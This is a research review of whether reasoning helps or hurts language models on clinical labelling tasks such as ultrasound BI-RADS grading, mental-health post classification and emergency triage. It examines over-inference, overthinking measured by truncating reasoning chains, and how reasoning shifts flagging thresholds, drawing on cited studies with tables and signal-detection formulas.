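The most recent comparison is among the most favourable to reasoning models. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 open models on 1,173 Chinese reports from three hospitals and classed 18 of the models as reasoning models. Two of the seven tasks asked for a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious a breast finding looks.

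| Task | Reasoning models | General models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a basic error in the text | 43.5% | 32.1% | +11.4 |
| Identify non-standard terminology | 43.2% | 21.5% | +21.7 |
| Identify a mismatch between findings and conclusion | 59.4% | 56.1% | +3.3 |
| BI-RADS category from one type of scan | 44.4% | 31.6% | +12.8 |
| BI-RADS category from several types of scan | 65.0% | 51.0% | +14.0 |
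| Assess response to treatment (rated 1 to 5) | 3.41 | 2.41 | +1.00 |
| Recommend follow-up (rated 1 to 5) | 4.27 | 4.41 | −0.13 |

The reasoning models did better on six of the seven tasks and slightly worse on the seventh, where the difference was not statistically significant. They were still far behind specialists. On a subset of 30 reports, six ultrasound physicians averaged 85.6% at assigning a BI-RADS category from one type of scan, while the open models as a whole averaged 40.3%.

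The three error tasks are less like screening than their names suggest. Every report in the test sets contained exactly one error, and the model had to identify its type. Without error-free reports, the tests can't measure false alarms, which is how an over-suspicious model would do most of its harm.

### Mental health posts

Classifying texts about mental health is closer to screening, since a model has to decide whether a short statement shows stress, depression or a risk of suicide. *Mental-R1* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on eight human-labelled sets of such texts. The scores are weighted F1, an average across categories that gives more weight to common ones. GPT-5 reasons by default. The paper's own model, also called Mental-R1, is a small model that the researchers trained for these tasks.

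| Task and dataset | Categories | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Mental-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress (Dreaddit) | 2 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| Anxiety (DATD) | 2 | 52.2 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 57.0 | 63.6 |
| Suicide risk (SDCNL) | 2 | 48.5 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 51.2 | 61.8 |
| Loneliness (FIG) | 2 | 78.2 | 84.6 | 74.5 | 81.4 | 91.6 |
| Depression level (LT-EDI) | 3 | 35.6 | 26.4 | 33.2 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
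| Depression severity (DepSeverity) | 4 | 49.1 | 62.6 | 52.7 | 62.2 | 78.9 |
| Suicide risk severity (RSD) | 4 | 42.0 | 43.2 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 50.1 |
| Loneliness intensity (LID) | 4 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 38.4 |

R1 scored higher than V3 on six datasets, matched it on loneliness intensity, and scored 9.2 points lower on depression level. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on seven and matched it on suicide risk. On average, R1 led V3 by 2.7 points and GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 6.2. None of the four did well at detecting suicide risk, a yes-or-no task on which all scored close to 50.

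Training for the task made a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues trained Mental-R1 from Qwen3-8B, using reinforcement learning to reward correct labels and a fixed order of reasoning. The model first identifies what happened to the person, then how the person judged the event and their ability to cope, then their reaction, and finally their mental state. The training also encouraged varied wording in the early stages and more certainty in the later ones. Mental-R1 averaged 65.3, compared with 53.3 for GPT-5, a far larger model without this training.

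Reasoning alone doesn't explain that result. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same base model, with reasoning in any form, averaged 54.5, about 11 points below the full method. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 51.6. Removing the schedule for variety and certainty lowered the full method's average to 59.8, and removing the fixed stages lowered it to 62.1. Wang and colleagues did not test Mental-R1 without its reasoning, so some of its advantage may come from learning how the annotators used the labels. The prompts for the depression tasks listed the permitted levels without defining them, so an untrained model had no stated boundary between "mild" and "moderate".

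### What separates gains from losses

One explanation is that reasoning helps when a task has many categories. In a February 2026 sentiment study of 504 configurations of models and settings, F1 fell by up to 19.9 points with reasoning when there were two categories, and rose by up to 16.0 points when there were 27 categories of emotion. But the 19.9-point loss comes from a single pair of models and disappears when the prompt includes a few examples, so it is poor evidence that reasoning harms yes-or-no classification in general.

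Two of the mental health datasets allow a closer comparison of tasks because they label the same posts in different ways. Dreaddit labels whether the writer is stressed, and DepSeverity assigns one of four levels of depression risk. On stress, R1 led V3 by 1.4 points and GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 1.5. On depression severity, the leads were 13.4 and 9.5 points. Wang and colleagues' training experiments followed the same pattern. Ordinary reinforcement learning with reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning by 16.5 points on severity and trailed it by 0.9 on stress. Because the posts were the same, their length or style can't explain the contrast. However, the two tasks differ in subject as well as in the number of categories.

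Across all eight datasets, the number of categories predicts much less. R1's average lead over V3 was 4.2 points on the four yes-or-no tasks and 1.3 on the others, where its loss on depression level lowered the average. GPT-5's average lead over GPT-4o was 4.5 points on the yes-or-no tasks and 7.8 on the others. The number of categories also can't explain the diagnosis-code results. Every question there had a yes-or-no answer, but the DeepSeek pair's results ranged from a gain of 34 points to a loss of 13.

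How much the model must infer to get from the record to the label may matter more. DeepSeek's largest gain came on Z51, where the model had to work out the category from treatments. Reasoning changed little on sepsis and heart attack, which were probably in the term list. This fits the Qwen3 results on the BRIDGE benchmark, where thinking helped most with diagnosis from long notes. It also fits the older finding by Sprague and colleagues that prompting models to reason mainly helps with mathematics and logic.

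This tendency has large exceptions. DeepSeek's reasoning model gained 16.3 points on lipid disorders, which records usually name, and lost 13.0 on the combined heart and kidney code, which requires several findings. Among the ultrasound study's five tasks with fixed labels, the reasoning models gained least on comparing a report's findings with its conclusion, although that task seems to call for reasoning. They gained most on terminology, where much of the difficulty is knowing the accepted terms. An evaluator can use task complexity to decide what to test first, but not to predict the result for a particular label.

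### Why the model pairs cannot isolate reasoning

The reasoning and general models in the ultrasound study differed in release date as well as in reasoning. All ten of its open models from 2026 were reasoning models, and all six general models were older. Newer models also did better overall. On a composite score from 0 to 1, models released up to July 2025 averaged 0.45 and those from April 2026 averaged 0.59. Much of the apparent benefit of reasoning could therefore be general progress over that period. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating the difference between the two groups as a causal effect of reasoning.

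The very small p-values in that study don't remove this problem, because the researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling the reports while keeping the same 24 models. This shows that the gap would probably persist with other reports, but not that it would persist with six other general models. The grouping is also debatable, since DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as a reasoning model and its successor V3.2 as a general one, although both can run with thinking on or off.

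The models also differ in size and training data. Mustafa and colleagues' weakest reasoning model, QwQ-32B, has less than half the parameters of Llama 3.3 70B, so its lower score may have little to do with reasoning. In the study of 300 patients, the general models came from older generations than R1 and o3, and the researchers used public chat websites, where companies can change the model without notice.

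Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so the two have the same size and much of the same early training. Their later training still differs, and the readmission result shows that the reasoning model in a pair can fail for reasons that don't affect another reasoning model.

The table lists some of the more closely matched comparisons, along with the ultrasound result. Differences are in points of the measure shown, and a plus sign means the reasoning model did better.

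| Task | Reasoning model against general model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ten diagnosis codes | DeepSeek Reasoner against DeepSeek Chat | +4.0 accuracy |
| Ten diagnosis codes | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking against Gemini 2.0 Flash | +3.4 accuracy |
| Death, from discharge summaries | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | +0.5 AUROC |
| Readmission, from discharge summaries | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | −29.2 AUROC |
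| Readmission, from discharge summaries | o3-mini against GPT-4o | +11.7 AUROC |
| BI-RADS category, one type of scan | 18 reasoning models against 6 general models | +12.8 accuracy |
| Stress, two categories | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | +1.4 weighted F1 |
| Depression level, three categories | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | −9.2 weighted F1 |
| Depression severity, four categories | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | +13.4 weighted F1 |

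## How reasoning adds conclusions the record does not support

Reasoning seems to help most when a model has to work out a label from indirect evidence. In screening, looking for indirect evidence can reduce accuracy, because the model may treat irrelevant details in a record as meaningful. This can lead to over-inference, which is reaching a label through conclusions that the record does not support.

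### One note, sentence by sentence

Consider an invented emergency note: "F34. Cut to L forearm, broke glass washing up. PMH depression, intentional OD 2019. 4 sutures, home." PMH stands for past medical history and OD for overdose. The labelling guide asks whether the patient harmed herself in the episode that led to this visit, and the reference label is "no". A model might reason like this:

| Sentence in the reasoning | How it relates to the note |
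|---|---|
| 1. The patient has a forearm cut and has taken an intentional overdose. | True, but the date of the overdose has gone |
| 2. People who self-harm often cut their forearms and may give another explanation. | True of some people, but says nothing about this patient |
| 3. The cut may have been deliberate. | A supposition |
| 4. Given the deliberate cut and the overdose, the note describes self-harm. | Treats the supposition as a finding and the old overdose as current |
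| 5. The answer is yes. | Wrong label |

Each step is small, but the error enters between sentences 3 and 4, where "may have been" is dropped. The model then generates its answer from text that includes the claim that the cut was deliberate, as well as from the note. A nurse might reasonably suspect the same thing and would ask the patient, but the model has only the note.

Reasoning can depart from the reference label in other ways, which need different remedies. "The patient took an overdose today" is a false statement that a reader can check against the note. "The cut was deliberate" is an unsupported inference because it might be true, but the note doesn't establish it. "The patient has a history of self-harm, so the answer is yes" starts from a valid inference but breaks the labelling convention, which counts only the present episode. If the prompt leaves out that convention, a model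 can give this answer without being mistaken about the patient.

Sometimes the reference label is wrong. If a note says that the patient cut her arm with a razor "to stop feeling numb", an annotator searching for the words "self-harm" might enter "no". A model that correctly answered "yes" would then be marked wrong.

*The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) found many disputable errors of this kind in 162 examination cases. When the answer options were removed and the models answered in free text, 18 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers did not match the key. Clinicians on the research team judged 17 of them clinically reasonable, in some cases because guidelines had changed or another treatment was equivalent. Counting those 17 as correct would raise the model's accuracy from 88.9% to 99.4%. The higher figure may be too high, since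 only one physician reviewed the open answers for one of the two models, and free text leaves more room for defensible disagreement than a yes-or-no label. DeepSeek-R1's errors were more mixed and included contradictory reasoning, circular reasoning and missed alternative diagnoses.

### Errors in the reasoning text

Wu and colleagues, who found that a reasoning prompt lowered most models' scores on clinical text, also examined the reasoning itself, starting with its length. For GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and the medical model Me-LLaMA 70B, they sorted the outputs for each task into ten equal groups by word count and compared each group's score with the score for direct answers to the same items.

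Scores with reasoning fell as the reasoning got longer, and direct-answer scores fell less steeply. The relative loss from reasoning grew from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from about 5% to 22% for Me-LLaMA. Part of that increase may come from measuring the loss as a percentage, since direct-answer scores were lower on the items with long reasoning.

Next they measured how closely the reasoning kept to the record. A program called cTAKES extracted the medical concepts from both texts. With C_x for the set of concepts in the record and C_r for the set in the reasoning, the two measures are:

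overlap = |C_r ∩ C_x| ÷ |C_r ∪ C_x|

coverage = |C_r ∩ C_x| ÷ |C_x|

Suppose the program finds four concepts in the forearm note (cut, depression, overdose, sutures) and three in the reasoning (cut, overdose, self-harm). Two of the five distinct concepts appear in both texts, so overlap is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. Coverage is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, because the reasoning includes two of the note's four concepts. In the study, higher values on both measures were associated with higher scores and smaller losses from reasoning. The analysis included only models that gave a valid answer more than 90% of the time, so badly formatted answers are unlikely to explain much of the pattern.

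Overlap is still a crude measure of over-inference because it depends only on which concepts appear, not on what the model says about them. Treating the 2019 overdose as if it happened today does not lower the score on either measure. Overlap also falls when a correct inference introduces a new concept, such as a disease identified from its treatment.

The third analysis compared the words in reasoning that led to correct and incorrect answers, after removing any word that also appeared in the record. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) and "pft" (pulmonary function test) were more typical of incorrect answers. Names of diseases and treatments were more typical of correct ones. A model can easily misread abbreviations that have several meanings, such as "OD", which can mean overdose, once daily or the right eye. But the numbers may be more typical of incorrect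 answers only because tasks with many laboratory values are harder.

The most direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who had OpenAI's o3 judge models' reasoning on three hospital-record tasks, one on predicting death and two on diagnosis. A hallucination was any claim that neither the record nor medical knowledge supported, which includes both false statements and unsupported inferences. An omission was an important fact left out of the reasoning, and incomplete reasoning was not developed enough to justify the answer. The last column of the table shows how much the reasoning prompt changed each model's overall score on all 87 tasks.

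| Model | Hallucination | Omission | Incomplete | Score change, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | −3.0 |
| Me-LLaMA 70B | 27.5% | 87.8% | 96.8% | −3.0 |

A clinical expert checked the judge on a random sample of 200 and agreed with 97% of its hallucination flags. The expert also found cases where the model had treated a past condition as current, as in the forearm example. The 97% is a positive predictive value, so it does not measure how many hallucinations the judge missed. If the judge caught only half of GPT-4o's hallucinations, the true rate would be about 15%, not 7.7%.

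The table also suggests that hallucination alone doesn't explain the lost accuracy, since GPT-4o hallucinated least and lost the most points. This comparison is loose because the error rates come from three tasks and the score changes from 87. But a hallucination in the reasoning doesn't necessarily change the answer, and models can also answer wrongly without hallucinating.

All four models were prompted to reason rather than trained to do so. Studies disagree on whether training models to reason makes them hallucinate more. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which training on examples followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, and another in which reinforcement learning often increased it, even after training on examples.

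### Why long reasoning and wrong answers go together

Bajwa and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning, including one chain of 56 steps, and took this as a sign of overthinking. However, they had no way to separate the length of the reasoning from the difficulty of the case. A confusing note can make a model write more and also make it more likely to be wrong, and in that case shortening the reasoning wouldn't help.

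Wu and colleagues' comparison is stronger because it uses the same items for reasoning and direct answers. Even so, reasoning of any length might reduce accuracy most on hard notes.

The length of a model's reasoning can also change for reasons unrelated to the question's difficulty. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models think too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. When the researchers added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 models wrote about 42 more tokens of reasoning for each one.

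### Cutting the reasoning short

A better test keeps the reasoning fixed and varies how much of it the model can use. The researcher saves a finished chain of reasoning, cuts it off after each step in turn, adds text that ends the thinking, and makes the model answer from what remains. With the forearm note, the model might answer "no" after sentence 2 and "yes" after sentence 4. If that difference persists when the model answers several times, sentences 3 and 4 must have changed the answer, because the record, the model and the earlier sentences are the same at both cuts.

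Two studies from 2026 use this method. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (June 2026), Caldarella, Talon and colleagues distinguished two kinds of surplus reasoning. It is merely verbose if the model reaches the right answer early and still gives it at the end, and harmful if at least one shortened version of the reasoning yields the right answer but the full version yields a wrong one. They forced early answers by adding a line that began "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem".

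On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 scored 37.0% with no reasoning and 55.8% with its full reasoning. If each reasoning chain had stopped at its first correct answer, the score would have been 77.9%. By this measure, Qwen3 reached the right answer and then moved away from it on 22.1% of the questions. InternS1, another open model, did so on 20.3%.

Those figures need careful interpretation because finding the first correct answer requires the answer key. The method also counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options at ten cuts would be right at least once 94% of the time. With a yes-or-no label, five random guesses would include a correct one 97% of the time, so an evaluator who applied this rule to screening notes could find a "lost" correct answer in almost every note the model got wrong.

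Luck probably doesn't explain all of the lost answers, though. Guessing should produce more of them on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, but Caldarella and colleagues found a rate of 0.11 on multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on free-form ones. They also had another model classify the errors in 4,842 harmful reasoning chains from image-based tests. Most errors were misreadings of the image or failures of logic, a category that includes unsupported conclusions and unjustified changes of answer. Arithmetic slips were much less common.

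The October study, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the role of luck by collecting 16 answers at every cut. It covered six open reasoning models and 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, with 16 chains for each question and a cut roughly every 256 tokens. If P(k) is the share of correct answers after cut k, the loss for a chain is:

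loss = highest P(k) at any cut − P(full chain)

The loss averaged 9.03 points, ranging from 1.83 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, to 16.98 on GPQA. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after the best cut.

Choosing the best cut afterwards exaggerates the loss, because the formula can never give a negative number and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high by chance. Suppose reasoning made no difference to a chain, and the model had a 50% chance of being right at each of 20 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut would still average about 73% correct, an apparent loss of 23 points. Real chains are often less noisy, because many are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

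Guan and colleagues checked how the number of answers per cut affected the estimated loss. The estimate was 11.07 points with four answers, 9.87 with eight, 9.34 with twelve and 9.03 with all sixteen. It was still falling at sixteen, so the real loss is probably somewhat smaller than 9 points.

Less flexible stopping rules improved accuracy much less. Full reasoning scored 72.3%. Picking the best stopping point for every chain raised this to about 81%, compared with about 76% for picking one length limit per question and about 73% for choosing only between no thinking and full thinking on each question. All three figures rely on the answer key, so even a perfect rule for when to switch thinking off would have added less than a point. Switching it off for every question would have lowered accuracy to 36%.

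Results from reasoning limits set in advance also suggest that extra reasoning can cause a small net loss in accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 at set reasoning lengths on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics contest. Accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000, a difference of about half a problem.

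Easy questions are a closer match for screening, and the evidence that reasoning reduces accuracy on them is weak. Aggarwal and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3 on simple questions from 72 fields, with thinking on and off. Thinking changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +3.7 points, and they report "limited evidence" of significant harm. However, the test had little ability to detect harm because they kept only questions that another model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, and most of the Qwen3 models scored above 95%.

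The same paper does include individual questions that a model got wrong after reasoning about them. When asked who sang "Thank U, Next", a model considered Ariana Grande, repeatedly expressed doubt and settled on Lady Gaga. Another example looks more like a labelling dispute. When asked which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, a model considered "ozone layer" but chose "stratosphere", the layer that contains it. This was marked wrong because the answer key listed "ozone layer".

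None of these experiments used clinical records. They show that reasoning can lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one, but they do not measure how often this happens when a label depends on one phrase in a note.

### Does putting a judgement into words make it worse?

Besides over-inference, another hypothesis is that verbal reasoning makes some judgements worse, whatever its content. Psychologists have found that people who describe a face in words can become worse at recognising it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* whether language models have similar weaknesses.

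One study tested models on three kinds of task where people do worse when they deliberate, and where the researchers expected models to face similar limits. In the first, a model sees strings of letters built by a hidden set of rules and decides whether new strings fit those rules. The other two were recognising faces and learning categories that have exceptions. Reasoning lowered performance on all three. The largest reported gap was on the letter strings, where the reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 points below GPT-4o.

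They also tested three tasks, including spotting logical inconsistencies, where thinking worsens people's performance but they expected models to differ. Reasoning either improved the models' performance on these tasks or left it unchanged. So the hypothesis applies only where the pattern is hard to put into words and the model has no way around that difficulty, which is narrower than the idea that models inherit human weaknesses.

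Some clinical labels might fit that description. Annotators develop habits that aren't written in any guide, and a model shown a few of their decisions may imitate those habits better than it can explain them. Thinking stopped helping Qwen3 on the BRIDGE clinical tasks once the prompt included five examples, which would be consistent with this. But a model doesn't need subtle pattern recognition to label a note containing "took 30 tablets to end her life".

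Later results give the hypothesis mixed support at best. Its most striking evidence is a 36.3-point difference between two separately trained models, so reasoning may not account for all of it. Caldarella and colleagues' tests included questions about diagrams, where a model might be expected to see the answer more easily than explain it. All five of their image models did slightly better with reasoning, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Aggarwal and colleagues cite the hypothesis, but their easy questions mostly test knowledge, so the small effects they found neither confirm nor refute it.

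### Remedies with some evidence

Explicit criteria are the best-supported remedy. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, giving GPT-5.4 full category definitions nearly removed the effect of reasoning on its accuracy. For the forearm note, the prompt could say to count only self-harm that the note states and that led to this visit. This would exclude both the old overdose and the guess about the glass.

Worked examples also help, as they did for every Qwen3 model on BRIDGE, but it is still unclear why. Neither experiment measured whether the reasoning contained fewer unsupported conclusions, and Wu and colleagues didn't include examples in the prompts for their study of reasoning errors.

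Asking a model to reason less is simple and seems harmless on easy questions. Aggarwal and colleagues told Qwen3 models not to overthink, which shortened their reasoning by 23% and left accuracy at 96.7%. Adding "Let's think step by step" lengthened it by 10% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The instruction not to overthink lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on hard problems, so it suits short notes better than complicated diagnoses.

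Automatic early stopping has worked less well than the cutting experiments suggested it could. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that needs no answer key and ends the reasoning once the model's answer has stayed the same for several steps. Waiting for five steps roughly halved the length of the reasoning but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for two lowered it to 63.2%. Harmful cases rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and 14.1% under the two settings. Guan and colleagues adapted three published methods for limiting reasoning, and all three fell short of the best results possible for their type. An answer that stays the same for a few steps may be wrong, and stopping there prevents the model from correcting it.

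## How reasoning shifts the threshold and inflates confidence

Reasoning can change a label without adding any false or unsupported claim. It may make a model more likely or less likely to call a patient urgent. It also tends to push the probability of the chosen label towards 0 or 1, which makes the threshold hard to adjust afterwards. Measuring accuracy alone doesn't detect either of these changes.

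### Separating discrimination from the threshold

Two models can have the same accuracy and make opposite mistakes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well models decide when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

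Signal detection theory measures discrimination and threshold separately. It assumes that a model gives every record a score, that the scores of cases and non-cases form two bell curves of equal width, and that the model flags every record above some cut. Two numbers then describe the model:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The distance d′ between the centres of the two curves is measured in standard deviations, and a value of 0 means no discrimination. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the model is biased against flagging and negative when it is biased towards flagging.

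For example, a model with a sensitivity of 0.84 and a false positive rate of 0.16 has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If its threshold for flagging a case rises but it discriminates as well as before, its sensitivity might fall to 0.50 and its false positive rate to 0.023. Its d′ is still 2, but c has risen to 1.

### Urgent or not in 1,057 Korean conversations

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, gave models the transcripts of 1,057 conversations between triage nurses and patients at three Korean hospitals. The nurses had rated each patient on a five-level national scale. The researchers left out the two most urgent levels, so the models had to separate level 3, which counted as urgent, from levels 4 and 5. Of the patients, 761 (72.0%) were urgent.

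The table shows results without worked examples. The share flagged, d′ and c follow from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

| Model | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 0.645 | 0.581 | 62.7% | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36% | 0.392 | 0.723 | 48.4% | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 0.679 | 0.889 | 73.8% | 1.69 | 0.38 |
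| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 0.909 | 0.233 | 72.0% | 0.61 | −1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.501 | 0.723 | 56.3% | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 0.813 | 0.429 | 70.6% | 0.71 | −0.53 |
| Flagging everyone | 100% | 1 | 0 | 72.0% | undefined | undefined |

Of the two reasoning models, R1 flagged far fewer patients than V3, while Pro flagged far more than Flash. If reasoning caused these differences, it can either raise or lower the number of patients a model flags.

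R1 was 14.3 percentage points less accurate than V3, mostly because of its threshold. With its own d′ and V3's criterion, R1 would have scored about 58%, so weaker discrimination accounts for about five points of the gap and its overly cautious threshold for about nine. The difference in d′ is fairly uncertain. It is about twice its standard error if the two models' answers are treated as independent, compared with about seven times for the difference between Flash and Pro.

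Accuracy shows little of the difference between Flash and Pro, which scored within two points of each other. Pro classified 761 patients correctly, the same number as a rule that flags everyone as urgent. That rule would also have an F1 of 0.837, higher than any model in the study's main comparison reached with either prompt. When most patients are urgent, a model can score well on both measures by flagging nearly everyone.

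Lee and colleagues also tried a few-shot prompt with one example conversation for each level. In it, they told the models to infer severity from context when information was missing and, if still unsure, to avoid under-triage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are). The prompt therefore combined examples with an instruction to lower the threshold.

| Model | Accuracy, zero-shot / few-shot | d′, zero-shot / few-shot | c, zero-shot / few-shot |
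|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.7% / 73.4% | 0.58 / 0.89 | −0.08 / −0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.4% / 60.7% | 0.32 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% / 73.5% | 1.69 / 0.80 | 0.38 / −0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% / 73.0% | 0.61 / 0.84 | −1.03 / −0.62 |

With few-shot examples, both DeepSeek models improved, but R1 stayed behind V3. Flash's accuracy barely changed, but its false positive rate rose from 11% to 67% and its d′, a measure of discrimination, fell by half. Lee and colleagues report that few-shot prompting improved every model, which is hard to reconcile with Flash's results. Flash and Pro discriminated about equally well with examples, so Flash's large lead over Pro without them depended on the prompt.

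Other work also suggests that a model's threshold depends on its prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the threshold as a property of the model and its prompt together. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about refusals of unsafe requests.

It is also unclear whether Gemini Flash answered without reasoning. Lee and colleagues classed only o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as reasoning models, but Flash reasons by default and they left most settings at their defaults. Flash took an average of 2.34 seconds per case and Pro took 16.76, so Flash probably reasoned briefly or not at all. The two models also differ in other ways.

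The researchers left OpenAI's o3 out of the main comparison because it allowed only a temperature of 1.0, while the other models ran at 0. They reported its results in a supplement. They say that o3, like R1, was slower and did worse than simpler models.

The reference labels seem reasonably good but may miss some urgent patients. Emergency physicians rated 50 of the cases again, agreed with the nurses on 46, and chose a more urgent level for the other four. The reported kappa of 0.793, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is possible only if all four were among the 14 patients in the sample whom nurses had labelled non-urgent and the physicians moved them to urgent. Some of the models' false alarms may therefore have been correct, which would matter most for a model like Pro that readily labels patients urgent.

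### Other triage tests

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The models read growing portions of 425 simulated conversations and assigned one of five urgency levels. Reasoning mostly lowered agreement with the reference level, although Gemma-4-E4B's agreement rose slightly.

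Without reasoning, the models mostly gave ratings of 2 and 3, on a scale where 1 is the most urgent. The models overestimated the urgency of many mild cases and underestimated that of some of the most urgent ones, so moving a single threshold would not fix their errors. On 50 of the conversations, the best model's agreement score was 0.295, while three emergency clinicians each scored at least 0.887.

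In a much larger study of real patients, the reasoning model agreed more closely with physicians. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti et al., 2026) compared models' ratings with those of physicians for 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.258 for GPT-5 Thinking and 0.176 for GPT-5 Instant.

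However, Thinking matched the physicians' exact level slightly less often than Instant did (39.5% vs. 40.1%). It probably made fewer large errors. Both modes rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, by an average of 0.26 levels for Thinking and 0.15 for Instant. DeepSeek v3.1 did better than either mode, with a kappa of 0.467.

Reasoning models also differ from one another in the direction of their errors. On *AcuityBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of under-triage but often rated patients' needs as more urgent than they were. GPT-5-mini missed urgent cases more often, though it had the lowest rate of over-triage. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a low threshold for flagging in the Korean study too.

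Written explanations show how reasoning might raise the threshold for calling a case an emergency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 33 responses under-triaged emergency cases, and 28 of those concerned an asthma attack. The model's explanation identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then stated that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. It cited the right evidence but set too high a standard of proof, although the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

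A higher threshold is sometimes useful. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors were recommendations for care that was too urgent. Two prompts that imitated human reasoning strategies raised accuracy on self-care cases from 13.4% to 24.6% and 29.8%, but lowered accuracy on emergencies from 100% to 99% and 98%. The test included only two emergency cases, repeated many times, so it gives little idea of how many real emergencies the models would miss with these prompts.

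Reasoning may help most when urgency depends on several findings together. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos et al., 2026) tested models that return a probability for every answer in one pass, without writing reasoning. The best of them reached 56% accuracy on emergency triage, compared with 85% for nurses in an earlier study.

Yang and colleagues also compared two of these models, Clef and Clef-flash, with the Qwen models they are based on. With their default reasoning settings, the Qwen models were 11 and 15 points more accurate on five tasks that required clinical judgement, but only 3 and 5 points more accurate across all 32 tasks. The single-pass models had also received further training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

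### Recall when false alarms must be rare

The triage studies measure each model at one threshold. An evaluator with a score for every record can raise the threshold until false alarms are rare, then check how many cases the model still finds. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that models usually caught fewer cases at these stricter thresholds when they reasoned, even when reasoning improved their accuracy.

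The experiments covered two yes-or-no tasks. In safety detection, a model classified a user's request or another model's response as safe or unsafe. In hallucination detection, it classified answers by whether they went beyond or contradicted a supplied passage. Neither task involved screening patients.

The study covered three groups of models:

- general models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with and without a request to reason
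- the reasoning models QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, with an empty thinking block to suppress reasoning
- a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned for safety detection, and two Lynx models fine-tuned for hallucination detection

The researchers scored each record by its rescaled label probability, read either without any reasoning or after the model had finished reasoning. They then measured recall at a threshold that kept the false positive rate at or below 1%.

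| Model and test | Accuracy, off / on | Recall at 1% false positives, off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, all safety tests | 76.9% / 80.6% | 40.0% / 13.8% |
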